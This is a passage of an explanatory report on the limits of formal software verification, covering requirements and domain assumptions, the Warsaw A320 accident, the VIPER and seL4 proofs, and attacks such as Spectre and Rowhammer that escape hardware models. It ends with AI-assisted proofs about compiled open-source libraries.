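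Ladkin's other main argument comes from the philosopher George Berkeley's criticism of John Locke. On a common reading, Locke held that people perceive only ideas in their minds, and that objects cause these ideas. Berkeley objected that people could then never check whether the ideas resembled the objects. Ladkin applied this to models. If designers had access to the world only through a model, they could not know that it was a model of an aircraft rather than of a turnip. If they have direct access, they can sometimes describe the world itself in the specification instead of a model.

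This defeats the view that nobody can ever judge whether a model fits the world. Smith did not hold that view, since his robot checks its model against the wheel. He claimed that no theory covers the relation between a model and the world, which leaves room for people to investigate it case by case. What they think to examine also limits their access to the world.

Ladkin's best cases are systems whose requirements are mathematical. If a program must calculate the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the right answer doesn't depend on a model of patients or missiles. The hardware can still break, so Ladkin would specify that either the answer is right or the hardware has failed. If the answer is wrong, the owner then knows to call a hardware engineer rather than the programmers. He treated human operators similarly, with specifications of the form "if the operator does this, the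 system will do that", and noted that parts of the crew manual for the Airbus A320 already had a formal specification. Such statements can be rigorous, but a passenger also needs the operator to do as specified, which Ladkin accepted is harder to ensure.

Ladkin conceded that in the cases that mattered most to Smith, the drug dispenser and the missile warning system, people may be unable to establish precisely whether the system does what its users intend. He concluded only that verification can "sometimes" show that a system does what people want. He and Smith disagreed about sleep partly because they meant different things by a proof of correctness. Ladkin said that he would certainly sleep better if someone proved those systems correct, but he meant a proof that they really were correct, whereas Smith was asking about the proofs that verifiers actually produce, which compare a program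 with a specification.

### Models inside models

Fetzer (1999) took up Smith's paper eleven years after his own attack on verification. Smith had drawn one model between the computer and the world, but Fetzer distinguished several. A specification is a model of a problem, and a program is a model of a possible solution. A high-level programming language, the kind people usually write in, is a model of an abstract machine, while a low-level language is a model of a physical one. Fetzer concluded that programmers need models embedded in other models.

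This account helps show where a proof can help. The moon was missing from the model of the problem, at one end, and Rowhammer occurs at the other, where the low-level model meets the physical chip. Between these ends, both sides of each step are mathematical, so a proof can connect them, as CompCert's theorem does. Ladkin arrived at a similar division differently. He separated a computer system into requirements, hardware and the "middleware" between them, and held that formal proof is well suited to the middleware.

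### Insufficient or useless?

Smith called proofs "very useful", mainly because trying to construct one forces people to state their model explicitly and reveals many simple errors. He also called a proof "at best added insurance", on top of experience with the system in its real setting. His argument establishes that proofs are insufficient, but his answer about sleep goes further than the argument supports. Removing one source of failure should be some comfort, provided that nobody removes the other safeguards in return.

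How much reassurance a proof gives depends on where failures come from. The 1960 alarm came from an unforeseen object, the 1979 alarm from simulated data in the live display, and the 1980 alarm from a broken chip combined with a badly designed message. A proof that the program met its specification would probably have prevented none of them. But three famous incidents are a poor sample, since testers may have caught many ordinary programming errors before they could cause an alarm.

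It is less clear whether constructing a proof would have led engineers to consider the moon. An engineer who had to write down "every echo comes from an object within range" might have wondered what lay beyond that range. But the Air Force had already written down natural causes of false alarms, and that had not been enough.

Smith thought the difficulty varies with the subject. He said modelling works best in what the computer scientist Terry Winograd called "systematic domains", where the relevant objects and their relations are clear in advance. His examples were warehouse inventories and the flight paths of aircraft approaching an airport, which he contrasted with negotiations between enemies. The water tank is also a systematic domain, but a missile warning system has to deal with anything that reflects radar, including objects an enemy has designed to deceive it.

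## How do assumptions about the world enter a specification?

Smith had complained that no theory covered the relation between a model and the world. In the 1990s Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, software researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories, had a more modest aim and developed a way to write down a design's assumptions about its surroundings, so that people who know those surroundings can check them.

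### The world and the machine

Michael Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, separates the machine, a computer with its software, from the environment where it will be installed. For a lift controller, the environment includes the shaft, the motor, the doors, the buttons and the passengers. Requirements are about the environment, so a customer can say, without mentioning the computer, that the lift should come when someone presses a button.

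The machine and the environment interact only through what Jackson calls shared phenomena, which are events and states that belong to both. When the controller switches the motor on, the same event happens in the computer and in the motor switch. A sensor at the second floor shares its state with a bit in the computer's memory. A passenger leaving the lobby is an event in the environment alone, and the controller doesn't detect it. Either the machine or the environment controls each shared phenomenon. The machine controls the motor switch, and the environment controls the sensor.

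The lift car's position is not shared, so the controller can bring the car to a floor only by relying on facts about the equipment. In Jackson's example, the sensor at a floor is on while the car is between 8.25 inches below the floor and 0.25 inches above it, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. The controller therefore switches the motor off when the sensor comes on, and the car stops a quarter of an inch below the floor. If a worn brake let the car travel 9 inches, the same action by the controller would leave the car three quarters of an inch above the floor.

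For some requirements, no such facts about the environment exist. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment cannot tell one passenger from another, so no program can do this, and the customer needs different equipment.

Some software does not depend on its surroundings in this way. Jackson (2015) distinguishes engineering "of" software, where the system is only the computer and the results are symbols, from engineering "with" software, where the system includes the physical and human world. Ladkin's example of a program that finds the greatest common divisor belongs to the first kind, while software for lifts and missile warnings belongs to the second.

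### What is the case and what is wanted

Jackson and Zave sorted statements about the environment by grammatical mood. An indicative statement, or domain assumption, describes what is true whatever the software does, such as how far an elevator car travels after the motor stops. An optative statement expresses a wish, such as for the car to stop level with the floor. They set out the full framework in "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering" (1997). Zave later summed up its message by saying that, for requirements, the environment is "the only thing".

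A sentence's mood is often unclear from its wording. "Aircraft stay at least the minimum distance apart" could be indicative, stating a fact about aircraft, or optative, stating the requirement that air traffic control keep them apart. The University of Washington lecture slide *Optative or indicative?* uses this example to show the problem with confusing the two. If engineers write the distance down as a fact, they can no longer express the requirement. Worse, they could then "prove" that aircraft stay apart without having designed anything.

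Formal statements also need a link to the things they are about. Jackson calls this link a designation, an informal rule for recognising when a formal term applies. The rule "x is the mother of y" leaves it unclear whether stepmothers count, so "x is the genetic mother of y" is better. No proof can check a designation, and Jackson points out that the claim that a system meets its requirements can be no more accurate than these rules. In the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, a control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The indicator showed whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that moved the valve. Jackson thinks the mistake was easy to make because nobody had written down what "shut" meant.

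### Five descriptions and two proofs

Gunter, Gunter and colleagues (2000), in *A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications*, condensed the framework into five descriptions. A turnstile at a zoo illustrates them:

| Symbol | What it describes | At the turnstile |
|---|---|---|
| W | Domain assumptions | Nobody can push a locked barrier |
| R | Requirements | Nobody enters without paying |
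| S | Specification | When to send the lock and unlock signals |
| P | Program | The control software |
| M | The computer that runs the program | The turnstile's small computer |

Jackson calls M running P the machine. He also uses "specification" more narrowly than the first section did for the water tank. The tank's controller receives readings and sends a valve signal, but it has no direct contact with the water level, so Jackson would call "the level stays below 99 litres" a requirement. The specification would be that the controller sends the closing signal whenever a reading is 97 or more.

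Two things then need proof, where the symbol ⊢ means "entails":

- W, S ⊢ R: if the domain assumptions are true and the machine behaves as specified, the requirement holds.
- M, P ⊢ S: if the computer works as described, the program makes it behave as specified.

People who understand the environment are responsible for the first proof, and the programmer is responsible for the second. The proof that seL4's code meets its specification is an example of the second. Together, the two proofs show that W, M and P entail R, so the unverified assumptions that the first section called U fall into two groups, those about the computer and those about everything else.

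Jackson insists that W and S entail R, which means that R must follow from them with no other knowledge. Every fact the argument uses therefore has to appear in W, where somebody can question it. If Jackson required only that R be true whenever W and S are, that could happen to hold because of some further fact about the world that nobody had mentioned.

Jackson and Zave (1995), in *Deriving Specifications from Requirements*, work through the example of a zoo turnstile. A visitor pushes the barrier part of the way, and it then turns by itself and moves the visitor into the zoo. The computer detects coins and pushes but not entries, and it can send signals that lock and unlock the barrier. The main requirement is that the number of entries never exceeds the number of coins.

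This cannot serve as a specification. Jackson and Zave allow a specification to mention only shared phenomena, to constrain only what the machine controls, and to depend only on what has already happened. The requirement mentions entries, which the computer cannot detect. The computer cannot make anyone insert a coin either, so it has to prevent entries indirectly, using two facts about the turnstile:

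1. Pushes and entries alternate, starting with a push, so there are never more entries than pushes.
2. Nobody can push the barrier while it is locked, provided that the lock and unlock signals have alternated.

The first fact means that keeping pushes from exceeding coins is enough. This is stricter than what the customer asked for, but it has to be, because nothing can stop a visitor from entering after a push. The second fact means that the computer can enforce this limit by never unlocking the barrier while pushes equal coins, and by locking it when a push uses up the last coin.

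The derivation cannot continue until someone examines the turnstile to find out how quickly the computer must lock it. The turnstile's hydraulic damping ensures at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry, and at least 10 more before the next push, so the computer has 760 milliseconds to lock it. It is better to wait for some of that time, because another coin may arrive and make locking unnecessary.

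Trying to derive the specification can reveal an assumption that nobody had written down, but it does much less to reveal that an assumption is false. For example, the zoo's proof assumes that visitors enter only by pushing the barrier. A visitor who jumps over the barrier makes that assumption false. The proof is still valid, but the visitor has entered without paying.

### Assumptions that contradict the specification

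W must also be consistent with S, because contradictory premises would entail any requirement, including "everyone enters free". For a machine that reacts to its surroundings, finding one example that satisfies all the premises is not enough to rule this out.

Suppose someone adds an assumption to the turnstile's W that the barrier receives an unlocking signal at least once an hour, perhaps because an older turnstile worked that way. W and S can both be true on a busy afternoon, but on a night when nobody pays, W requires a signal that S forbids. No run of the modelled system includes such a night, so it is possible to prove both that nobody enters on that night and that a hundred people do. A proof from W and S can therefore look complete and still give the zoo no protection on quiet nights.

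Gunter and colleagues therefore require a stronger test than finding one consistent example. Whatever the environment does within the limits of W, the machine must have some possible response, and none of its responses may contradict W. The hourly signal fails this test. It was also a poor candidate for W because W should contain only what is true whatever the machine does, and the machine controls the unlocking signal.

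### The landing at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. Software engineers have used the accident ever since to teach why domain assumptions matter. Lecture slides by Daniel Jackson (2007) present it under the heading "environmental assumptions" and mention the wet runway. The official report, the Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), largely supports this reading, but water explains only part of the accident.

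After landing, an A320 slows down with its wheel brakes, ground spoilers (wing panels that destroy lift) and thrust reversers, which direct engine exhaust forwards. Deploying spoilers or reversers in the air can be deadly. In 1991 a reverser deployed in flight on a Lauda Air Boeing 767, and all 223 people on board died. The requirement R is therefore that reverse thrust must never operate in the air and must be available promptly on the runway.

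The software has no direct way to observe that the aircraft is on the runway. It uses the landing gear instead. According to the commission, once the pilots had selected them, the devices worked as follows:

- The reversers deployed if the shock-absorbing struts on both main legs were compressed, which took a load of at least 6,300 kg on each.
- The spoilers extended if both struts were compressed or if the wheels on both main legs were turning faster than 72 knots.
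- The wheel brakes worked once the wheels on both legs were turning faster than 0.8 times a reference speed that the brake computer calculated. Elsewhere the report gives this threshold as 72 knots.

For the reversers, S is the first rule. W has to contain two assumptions to match the two halves of R:

- W1: if both struts are compressed, the aircraft is on the ground.
- W2: if the aircraft has landed, both struts are compressed almost at once.

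S and W1 together imply that the reversers never deploy in the air, while S and W2 imply that they are available promptly after landing. W2 was false for nine seconds at Warsaw.

The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change of wind, and added about 20 knots to their approach speed, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. They also banked to the right against a crosswind, but by then the wind was blowing mostly from behind. The right leg touched down 770 metres along the 2,800-metre runway, at a ground speed of 170 knots. At that speed the wings still carried much of the aircraft's weight, so the left strut was not compressed enough to register until nine seconds and 755 metres later. The spoilers were fully out two seconds after that, the wheel brakes took about four seconds to start working, and the reversers reached full power after five.

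The spoilers could also extend if the wheels on both legs were turning at 72 knots or more. Since they did not extend earlier, the wheels on at least one leg were presumably turning more slowly than that. The commission thought that the tyres had been aquaplaning, or sliding on a film of water, probably from the beginning, which can keep a tyre from spinning up. It also found that the treads on three of the four main tyres were badly worn. A light touchdown undermines both of the spoilers' conditions, since it leaves a strut extended and gives the tyre less grip, so the two are not independent evidence of a landing. The reversers had no wheel-speed condition, so aquaplaning cannot explain why they were late.

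The accident also raises a question of designation, because reasonable rules can disagree about whether an aircraft has landed when one set of wheels is on the runway and the wings still carry much of its weight. The commission concluded that the crew falsely believed both main legs were down. The software in effect used a stricter rule than the pilots did.

Prompt braking might not have saved the aircraft. The commission calculated that it needed about 310 metres more than it had. At the average deceleration it achieved, 2.1 metres per second squared, an aircraft at 170 knots (87.5 metres per second) needs 87.5² ÷ (2 × 2.1), or about 1,820 metres, to stop. At first contact 2,030 metres remained, so with prompt braking it might just have stopped in time. But tyres that carry little weight brake poorly, and this could easily have used up the 210-metre margin.

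The commission named the crew's decisions and actions as the cause, and the braking design and gaps in the manual as factors that affected them. The tailwind was well over the 10-knot limit, and the pilots could still have abandoned the landing. If W2 is claimed only for landings within the aircraft's limits, W must also include the assumption that pilots stay within those limits. The manuals did not agree on what the limits were. Lufthansa allowed up to 20 knots of extra speed in wind shear, and Airbus allowed 15.

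The commission found the aircraft serviceable and reported no departure from the braking logic. The accident could have happened even if the program had been proved to meet its specification. Because the pilots had no override, the commission recommended that Airbus study an emergency way to use the spoilers and reversers regardless of the logic. An override would help when W2 is false, but it would also weaken the protection against using the reversers in the air.

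The manual given to pilots obscured the problem. It describes the spoilers as extending when the main landing gear touches down, although the software has access only to sensors. In *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, Ladkin proposed listing every variable that stands for a condition in the world and giving the computer's version its own name, such as "sensed touchdown", so that a reader can at least ask when the two might differ.

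### Sensors and actuators

David Parnas, the critic of missile defence, and Jan Madey built this separation into a whole method of documentation in *Functional Documents for Computer Systems* (1995). Their four-variable model distinguishes monitored quantities in the world (m), the inputs that sensors deliver to the software (i), the outputs that the software produces (o), and the controlled quantities that actuators change (c). Five relations connect them. IN describes the sensors, SOF the software and OUT the actuators. NAT describes what nature and the existing equipment allow, and REQ describes what people want. The system is acceptable if, for all values of the four variables:

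IN(m, i) and SOF(i, o) and OUT(o, c) and NAT(m, c) together imply REQ(m, c).

For the water tank, m is the level, i the float's reading, o the signal to the valve and c the valve's position. A sticking float makes IN false, a slow valve makes OUT false, and a burst main that raises the inflow makes NAT false. Jackson's framework puts all three in W. The finer division is useful in practice because engineers can use it to work out which specialist to ask about each assumption.

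It also has a weakness, which the Warsaw accident illustrates, because whether the model exposes a false assumption depends on what engineers choose as the monitored quantity. If they choose "the aircraft is on the runway", IN has to connect this with the compression of the struts, and a reviewer can question the connection. If they choose the compression itself, IN is almost perfect, because nothing in the report suggests that the switches were faulty. REQ is then a statement about struts, and the false assumption appears nowhere in the model. Jackson's advice guards against this by stating requirements in terms of what the customer cares about, which here is whether the aircraft is on the runway.

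### How often are the requirements to blame?

Nancy Leveson, an MIT engineer who studies accidents, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) and elsewhere that nearly all accidents involving software come from unsafe requirements rather than coding errors. By requirements she means what the software has to do, which this report calls the specification. In the notation above, she claims that the second entailment usually holds in these accidents and that the first fails or rests on a false W.

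Some of her evidence comes from individual accidents. In December 1999 the Mars Polar Lander was lost, probably because its software mistook the jolt of its legs unfolding for touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground. The software requirements had not mentioned such false signals. This is almost the reverse of the Warsaw accident, since the lander's W1 was false. The loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter three months earlier, which Leveson has also analysed, fits less well. Ground software produced thruster data in pound-seconds although its written interface specification required newton-seconds, so the program did not meet its specification.

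Robyn Lutz's *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993) provides more systematic evidence, drawn from 387 software errors that engineers found while testing the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. The safety-related errors came most often from differences between the documented requirements and what the system needed, and from misunderstandings about how the software connected with the rest of the spacecraft. This evidence is limited to two related projects and to errors caught in testing, not accidents.

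Daniel Jackson's slides give stronger figures, with under 3 percent of software failures due to bugs in code and over 90 percent due to poor understanding of requirements, but they cite no study. In a 1994 survey of about 1,100 computer-related deaths, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie similarly attributed about 3 percent to software errors and over 90 percent to the interaction between people and computers, a much wider category than faulty requirements. Michael Jackson himself attributed the overdoses from the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine, perhaps the best-known software accidents, to "relatively straightforward programming errors".

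Classifying accidents is also difficult because, after almost any accident, an investigator can say that the requirements should have ruled it out. The Warsaw commission put the crew's decisions first, whereas someone who shared Leveson's approach would probably put the braking logic first. The evidence supports the claim that faulty requirements are a leading cause of software accidents, and probably a larger one than coding errors, but it doesn't establish that they cause "nearly all" of them.

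### Looking for missing assumptions

Leveson's remedy is hazard analysis, which starts from the harm rather than the program and works back to possible causes. In her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), engineers first list the losses they want to prevent and the system states that could lead to them. They then draw the system as a set of controllers, human and automatic, with the commands each gives and the feedback it receives. For each command, they ask whether it could be dangerous to give it, to fail to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they look for ways each dangerous case could arise, including a controller relying on an incorrect model of the world.

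For the A320's reversers, the first question leads to the Lauda Air accident and to W1. The second leads to an aircraft on the runway without reverse thrust, and so to W2. Engineers would then have to ask how the computer could classify a landed aircraft as airborne, and a pilot might mention that crews often land on one landing-gear leg in a crosswind. Asking these questions has a considerable advantage over proving the program correct, because such a proof starts from S and doesn't require anyone to consider how the computer could make this error.

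The four questions cover every command, but no rule ensures that the engineers think of every cause. The Air Force's list of natural causes of false radar alarms included meteors but not the moon, which nobody had thought of. The right question about Warsaw is also easy to recognise now that the accident has happened. Even so, engineers can use the analysis to turn a vague worry about the environment into something a test pilot can measure, such as how long both struts take to compress after a fast, banked landing on a wet runway.

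## How close to the physical machine can a proof reach?

Jackson's second entailment, M, P ⊢ S, relies on M, a description of the computer that runs the program. Engineers can take less on trust if they treat M as a specification and prove that the processor's circuits satisfy it. The proof then relies on a description of the circuits instead. They can repeat the step for the transistors and, in principle, for the physics of particles. Each step replaces one assumption with others about smaller and usually better-tested parts, but the lowest description remains an assumption.

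### VIPER

In the 1980s engineers at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a laboratory of the British Ministry of Defence, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for uses such as civil aviation and nuclear power plants. They kept it simple so that people could reason about it. It had few instructions and no ordinary interrupts, and it stopped if it detected an error in itself. The designers described it at four levels:

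- The top-level specification gives the effect of each instruction on the memory and the visible registers, the small stores inside the processor.
- The major-state model breaks each instruction into a sequence of events.
- The block model shows the main units, such as the one that does arithmetic, and how information passes between them.
- The gate-level design gives the logic circuits.

Cullyer and Pygott (1985), two of VIPER's designers, described "a chain of correspondence proof" that ran from the specification to the "ultimate realisation". In their 1987 paper, *Application of formal methods to the VIPER microprocessor*, they claimed that formal methods had been enough to prove that the gate-level designs conformed to the top-level specification.

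Avra Cohn, who worked on the proofs at Cambridge under a contract from the laboratory, knew that she had proved much less. *A Proof of Correctness of the Viper Microprocessor* reports her mechanical proof that the first two levels were equivalent. But both levels used the same symbol for the arithmetic unit, and the proof did not depend on what the symbol stood for, so the theorem would have held even if VIPER added wrongly. For the block model, she derived the effect of every instruction in several million inference steps, but did not finish comparing the results with the top level. At the gate level, Pygott used a simulation method called intelligent exhaustion. He called his report a formal proof, whereas Cohn reserved that term for a sequence of valid steps in an explicit logic. Nobody ever completed the formal verification of VIPER.

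Cohn's *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) argues that proof can't apply to a chip or to the intention behind it. People can only observe and measure a chip. The intention is in the architects' minds, and nobody can check with certainty that a formal statement captures it. A proof connects two descriptions, one meant to match the intention and the other meant to match the chip.

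VIPER showed that this was a practical concern. Cohn found minor errors in the top two descriptions that the designers had not intended and that were not evident in the manufactured chips. The chips were already in production when she began her work, and the manufacturers had apparently used different documents. The chips could therefore also contain errors missing from the descriptions. In her first formal version of the block diagram, Cohn accidentally swapped the names of two lines and derived plausible results from it. She noticed the mistake much later, by chance.

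The top-level specification also did not cover what happens when an operator resets the machine, so a completed proof of the block model would have left its reset behaviour unchecked.

Cohn's argument resembles Fetzer's, but she drew practical rules from it. She held that anyone who calls a system "verified" should name the levels of description involved, the features the proof leaves out and the conditions it assumes. She also guessed that the correctness of an abstract design contributed fairly little to the reliability of real systems, though she noted that reliability was not her field.

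Advertisements were less carefully worded, and one promised "a proof that the chip conforms" to its formal specification. In 1991 Charter Technologies, which had licensed VIPER technology, sued the Ministry of Defence for damages over such claims, and the Ministry contested the case. MacKenzie's *The fangs of the VIPER* discussed the affair in *Nature* that year. Charter went into liquidation before trial, so no court ruled on what a seller may call a proof.

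### Joining proofs into a stack

The proofs about VIPER used a method developed by Mike Gordon at Cambridge. Paulson (2023), in *Mike Gordon and hardware verification*, credits Gordon with the discovery that higher-order logic can model circuits easily, and in the same way whether the components are single transistors or contain thousands of them. A component becomes a statement about the signals on its connections. For an inverter, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, the statement INV(a, x) is that x is the opposite of a. An engineer joins two inverters by giving the shared wire one name:

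there is some x such that INV(a, x) and INV(x, b).

It follows that b = a, so an engineer can ignore x and treat the pair as a single component that copies its input.

Simple versions of this method wrongly prove that a short circuit meets every specification. If "power" means that a wire carries 1 and "ground" means that it carries 0, a wire that connects power directly to ground must carry both. Any specification follows from that contradiction, but a real short circuit overheats.

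The same idea of hiding what lies between two components makes it possible to join proofs about software and hardware. Suppose that a compiler turns a source program p into machine code c, which runs on a circuit. Two theorems are needed:

1. According to the instruction-set model, c does only what p allows.
2. The circuit, when loaded with c, does only what the instruction-set model allows.

Together, the two theorems show that the circuit does only what p allows. This conclusion doesn't mention the instruction-set model, so errors in that model no longer matter. The argument works only if both theorems use exactly the same model, and VIPER's verifiers and manufacturers did not use the same one. The theorems must also show that the circuit makes progress, because a dead processor would also do only what p allows.

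Computational Logic, a company in Texas, published the first well-known stack of this kind in 1989. It connected a small high-level language to an assembly language called Piton, and Piton to the gate-level design of a processor, the FM8502. Two members of the team, William Bevier and William Young, were among Fetzer's critics. The FM8502 was only a design, but the company's later FM9001 became a physical chip, and J Moore adapted the Piton proof to it.

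CakeML, a programming language with a verified compiler, is the best-known successor. In 2019 its developers joined the compiler to a verified processor called Silver. Their theorems extend from the source program to a circuit description in Verilog, a hardware design language. They ran Silver on an FPGA, a chip with configurable circuits. They still had to assume that their mathematical definition of Verilog was right, that the manufacturer's software translated the Verilog correctly into a configuration, that the FPGA worked, and that the memory attached to it responded as modelled. Team member Andreas Lööw later built a verified translator for part of Verilog, so proofs could reach closer to the hardware.

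Hardware companies have also adopted the lower half of such a stack. lowRISC's *Groundbreaking Formal Verification Further Enhances the Quality of CHERIoT-Ibex* (2025) describes proofs about a small processor designed by Microsoft to prevent common memory errors. The proofs show that, for any stream of instructions, the design performs the same memory operations as the formal specification of the instruction set. The trusted base includes the commercial verification tool the researchers used. lowRISC recommends combining the proof with conventional tests.

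Proofs about these layers are worth doing because they rule out mistakes that do happen. In 1994 Intel's Pentium processor gave wrong answers to some divisions because a table in its circuits had missing entries, and the company set aside $475 million to deal with the problem. A proof comparing the circuit with the rules of division would have exposed the mistake. It would not have exposed a scratch on one chip, but manufacturers can test each chip for that.

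### What seL4 still assumes

The proofs about the seL4 kernel start higher up. They show that the C code implements an abstract specification of the kernel, and for some configurations they also show that the specification enforces the separation of programs. On 32-bit ARM and on RISC-V, an open instruction set, automatic tools can check that the machine code matches the C. Below that, seL4 publishes a list of assumptions:

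| Assumption | Present state |
|---|---|
| The hand-written assembly code is correct | The team reviews it by hand |
| About 1,200 lines of boot code leave the kernel in the right starting state | The team proved an earlier version, but the current proof leaves boot code out |
| Caches and stored address translations do not affect what the kernel does | The proofs state this formally, and the team reviews the code that manages them by hand |
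| Memory behaves normally when the kernel itself uses it | The team proved the conditions it thinks necessary, but no checker confirms that it found them all |
| Devices with direct memory access (DMA) do not overwrite the kernel | Users must leave such devices out or verify their drivers |
| The hardware works as the formal model predicts | Only evidence from outside the proof can support this |
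| The model includes every channel that could leak a secret | False, because the model omits timing; this affects only the confidentiality proof |

The memory assumption is easy to overlook. The kernel protects programs from each other by controlling the tables that translate their addresses into physical memory locations. The kernel's own memory accesses pass through the same kind of table, so a mistake in that table could change what the kernel's code does. The proof handles this by showing that the kernel satisfies a list of conditions, but the people who wrote the list could have missed one.

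Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, once listed hardware "working according to specification" among its assumptions. It now assumes that the hardware works as the formal model predicts. The new wording is more accurate, since a chip can conform to its maker's manual and still differ from the model.

The list is a trustworthy account of the C code because the proof tools enforce it. A developer explains in the forum thread *Which code is verified?* that the proof fails if the kernel calls any C function in the file the tools process that has neither a proof nor an explicit assumption. But the file depends on the processor and the options chosen. A version of seL4 built for an unsupported processor has no complete proof, even though it may share most of its source code with the verified kernel.

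According to seL4, researchers could in theory remove all these specific assumptions, and the hard part is combining the necessary proofs in one framework. Work on xv6, a small operating system used for teaching, supports this. In 2026 researchers proved a theorem about its compiled kernel, including the assembly code. It starts with the machine switched off and covers eight processors running at once, interrupts, power cuts and a disk controller that writes directly to memory. Readers don't need to trust the compiler or the boot code, but they do need to trust the model of the processors and devices, which is larger than a model of one processor running alone.

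### Leaks through timing

An instruction-set model describes the visible effect of each instruction on registers and memory. It usually leaves out caches, which hold copies of recently used data, and predictors, which guess which way a program will branch. This omission lets chip designers make these parts faster without changing what programs compute. As a result, a chip can match its instruction set exactly and still leak secrets.

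Spectre, a family of attacks that researchers made public in January 2018, works this way. Suppose a program checks that a number x lies within a list A, reads entry x, and uses the value to choose a part of a table B:

1. The attacker supplies valid numbers many times, and the processor's predictor adapts to the check succeeding.
2. The attacker then supplies a number that points past the end of A to a secret byte, say 83. Before the check has finished, the processor goes ahead as if it will succeed and reads the byte.
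3. It uses 83 to fetch part 83 of B, which leaves a copy in the cache.
4. The check fails, and the processor discards the results. Registers and memory are as if the read had never happened.
5. The attacker times an access to each of the 256 parts of B. Part 83 is the fastest, so the secret is 83.

A proof that the program never reads past the end of A remains valid, because no such read occurs in the instruction-set model. The model omits both the discarded read and the time an access takes.

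Researchers have responded by adding leakage to the model. They record a list of every address that a program accesses and every branch that it takes, and call the program "constant-time" if the list does not depend on secrets. In symbols, with secret k, public input x and list L, the condition is

L(k, x) = L(k′, x) for all k, k′ and x.

A password check that stops at the first wrong character fails this test because the length of the list shows how many characters were right, while a check that always compares every character passes. To cover Spectre, later models also include the accesses that a processor makes after a wrong guess. The program above fails under these models because its list contains the address of part 83.

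Such a proof depends on the list including everything an attacker can observe. In 2022 the Hertzbleed attack showed that some processors change their speed according to the power they use, which depends on the data they process. Code could therefore take different amounts of time even when its list of addresses and branches was the same. In 2024 the GoFetch attack exploited Apple processors that sometimes treat data as an address and fetch what it points to. Both attacks recovered keys from code that programmers had written to be constant-time, though neither refuted a theorem about constant-time code.

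Gernot Heiser, one of the founders of the seL4 project, and his colleagues proposed a way to reason about timing without knowing how long anything takes. They assume only that an instruction's time depends on certain parts of the hardware's state. If the kernel gives each program its own share of those parts, or resets them before another program runs, one program cannot affect another's timing through them. Their assumption is much weaker than a full model of the processor, so it is more likely to be true. But the approach needs hardware that lets the kernel divide or reset every relevant part, and the group found that common processors did not allow this.

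### Memory that changes by itself

Rowhammer violates a more basic assumption. An ordinary model treats memory as a function m from addresses to values. After a program writes v to address a, the new memory m′ satisfies two equations:

m′(a) = v, and m′(b) = m(b) for every other address b.

Real memory chips store bits as electric charges that leak away, so the chip refreshes every cell, typically every 64 milliseconds. When a program repeatedly accesses one row of cells, charge leaks faster from the neighbouring rows, and a bit can flip before the next refresh, which makes the second equation false. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues caused such errors in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested.

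Timing leaks threaten proofs of secrecy, but a failure of the second equation threatens almost every proof about a program. In 2015 researchers at Google used Rowhammer to change the tables that determine which memory a program can reach, which gave them control of the whole machine. seL4 relies on the same kind of table to keep programs out of each other's memory.

Modelling bit flips is harder than adding a clock to the model. If the model lets any bit flip at any time, almost no useful property can be proved. An engineer could instead assume that at most one bit flips in each small block of memory, and prove that error-correcting memory repairs it. The theorem is valid, but it assumes a physical limit on bit flips. In 2018 researchers showed that an attacker could flip several bits together and get past the error correction in some machines, so the assumption is false for those machines.

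### Proofs about 123 libraries

Until recently, proofs that reached machine code required years of expert work. In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, reported proofs about the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Its researchers worked with Theorem, a formal verification company. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) presents the project as a response to AI systems that can easily find and exploit bugs.

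The libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests open-source software by fuzzing, which means running it on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs and watching for crashes. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a short piece of code that passes an input to the library. Claude turned the tests into specifications, which require that no permitted input causes a crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the property as a normal exit, without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion (a check that programmers put in their own code). The property covers inputs under 64 megabytes. The number of such inputs has over 150 million digits, so no fuzzer could try them all.

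Claude then wrote proofs about the RISC-V machine code. They total 180 million lines, according to the headline of the journalist Tom Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source* (2026). Rocq, a proof assistant formerly called Coq, checked them, so nobody had to read them. Because the proofs are about the machine code itself, they don't depend on the compiler being correct. CakeML instead addresses the risk of compiler bugs with a theorem about its compiler, which covers every program the compiler accepts. Each of Claude's proofs covers only one compiled program and may need repair after an update.

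The work also exposed bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden errors in software") lists several:

- A counter could fall too low during decompression and cause a write outside the permitted memory.
- An image decoder failed only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.
- A read outside the permitted range depended on the order of operations on files.
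- The widely used XML parser libexpat had a vulnerability.
- A logical error made it possible to get around a restriction on loading files.

Claude also fixed bugs and verified the corrected code. The image decoder shows why the limit on input size matters, because the theorem would not cover a similar bug that needed a 70-megabyte input.

According to RBC-Ukraine, Anthropic stresses that verified software can still have bugs, and that each guarantee covers only the properties, inputs and assumptions in its proof. The programs run in a single thread, include all their libraries in one file, and use a modelled version of Linux. Most phones and personal computers do not use RISC-V processors, so they run different machine code, which the proofs do not cover. The proved property also does not require correct output, so an image decoder that turned every photograph into a grey square would satisfy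 it.

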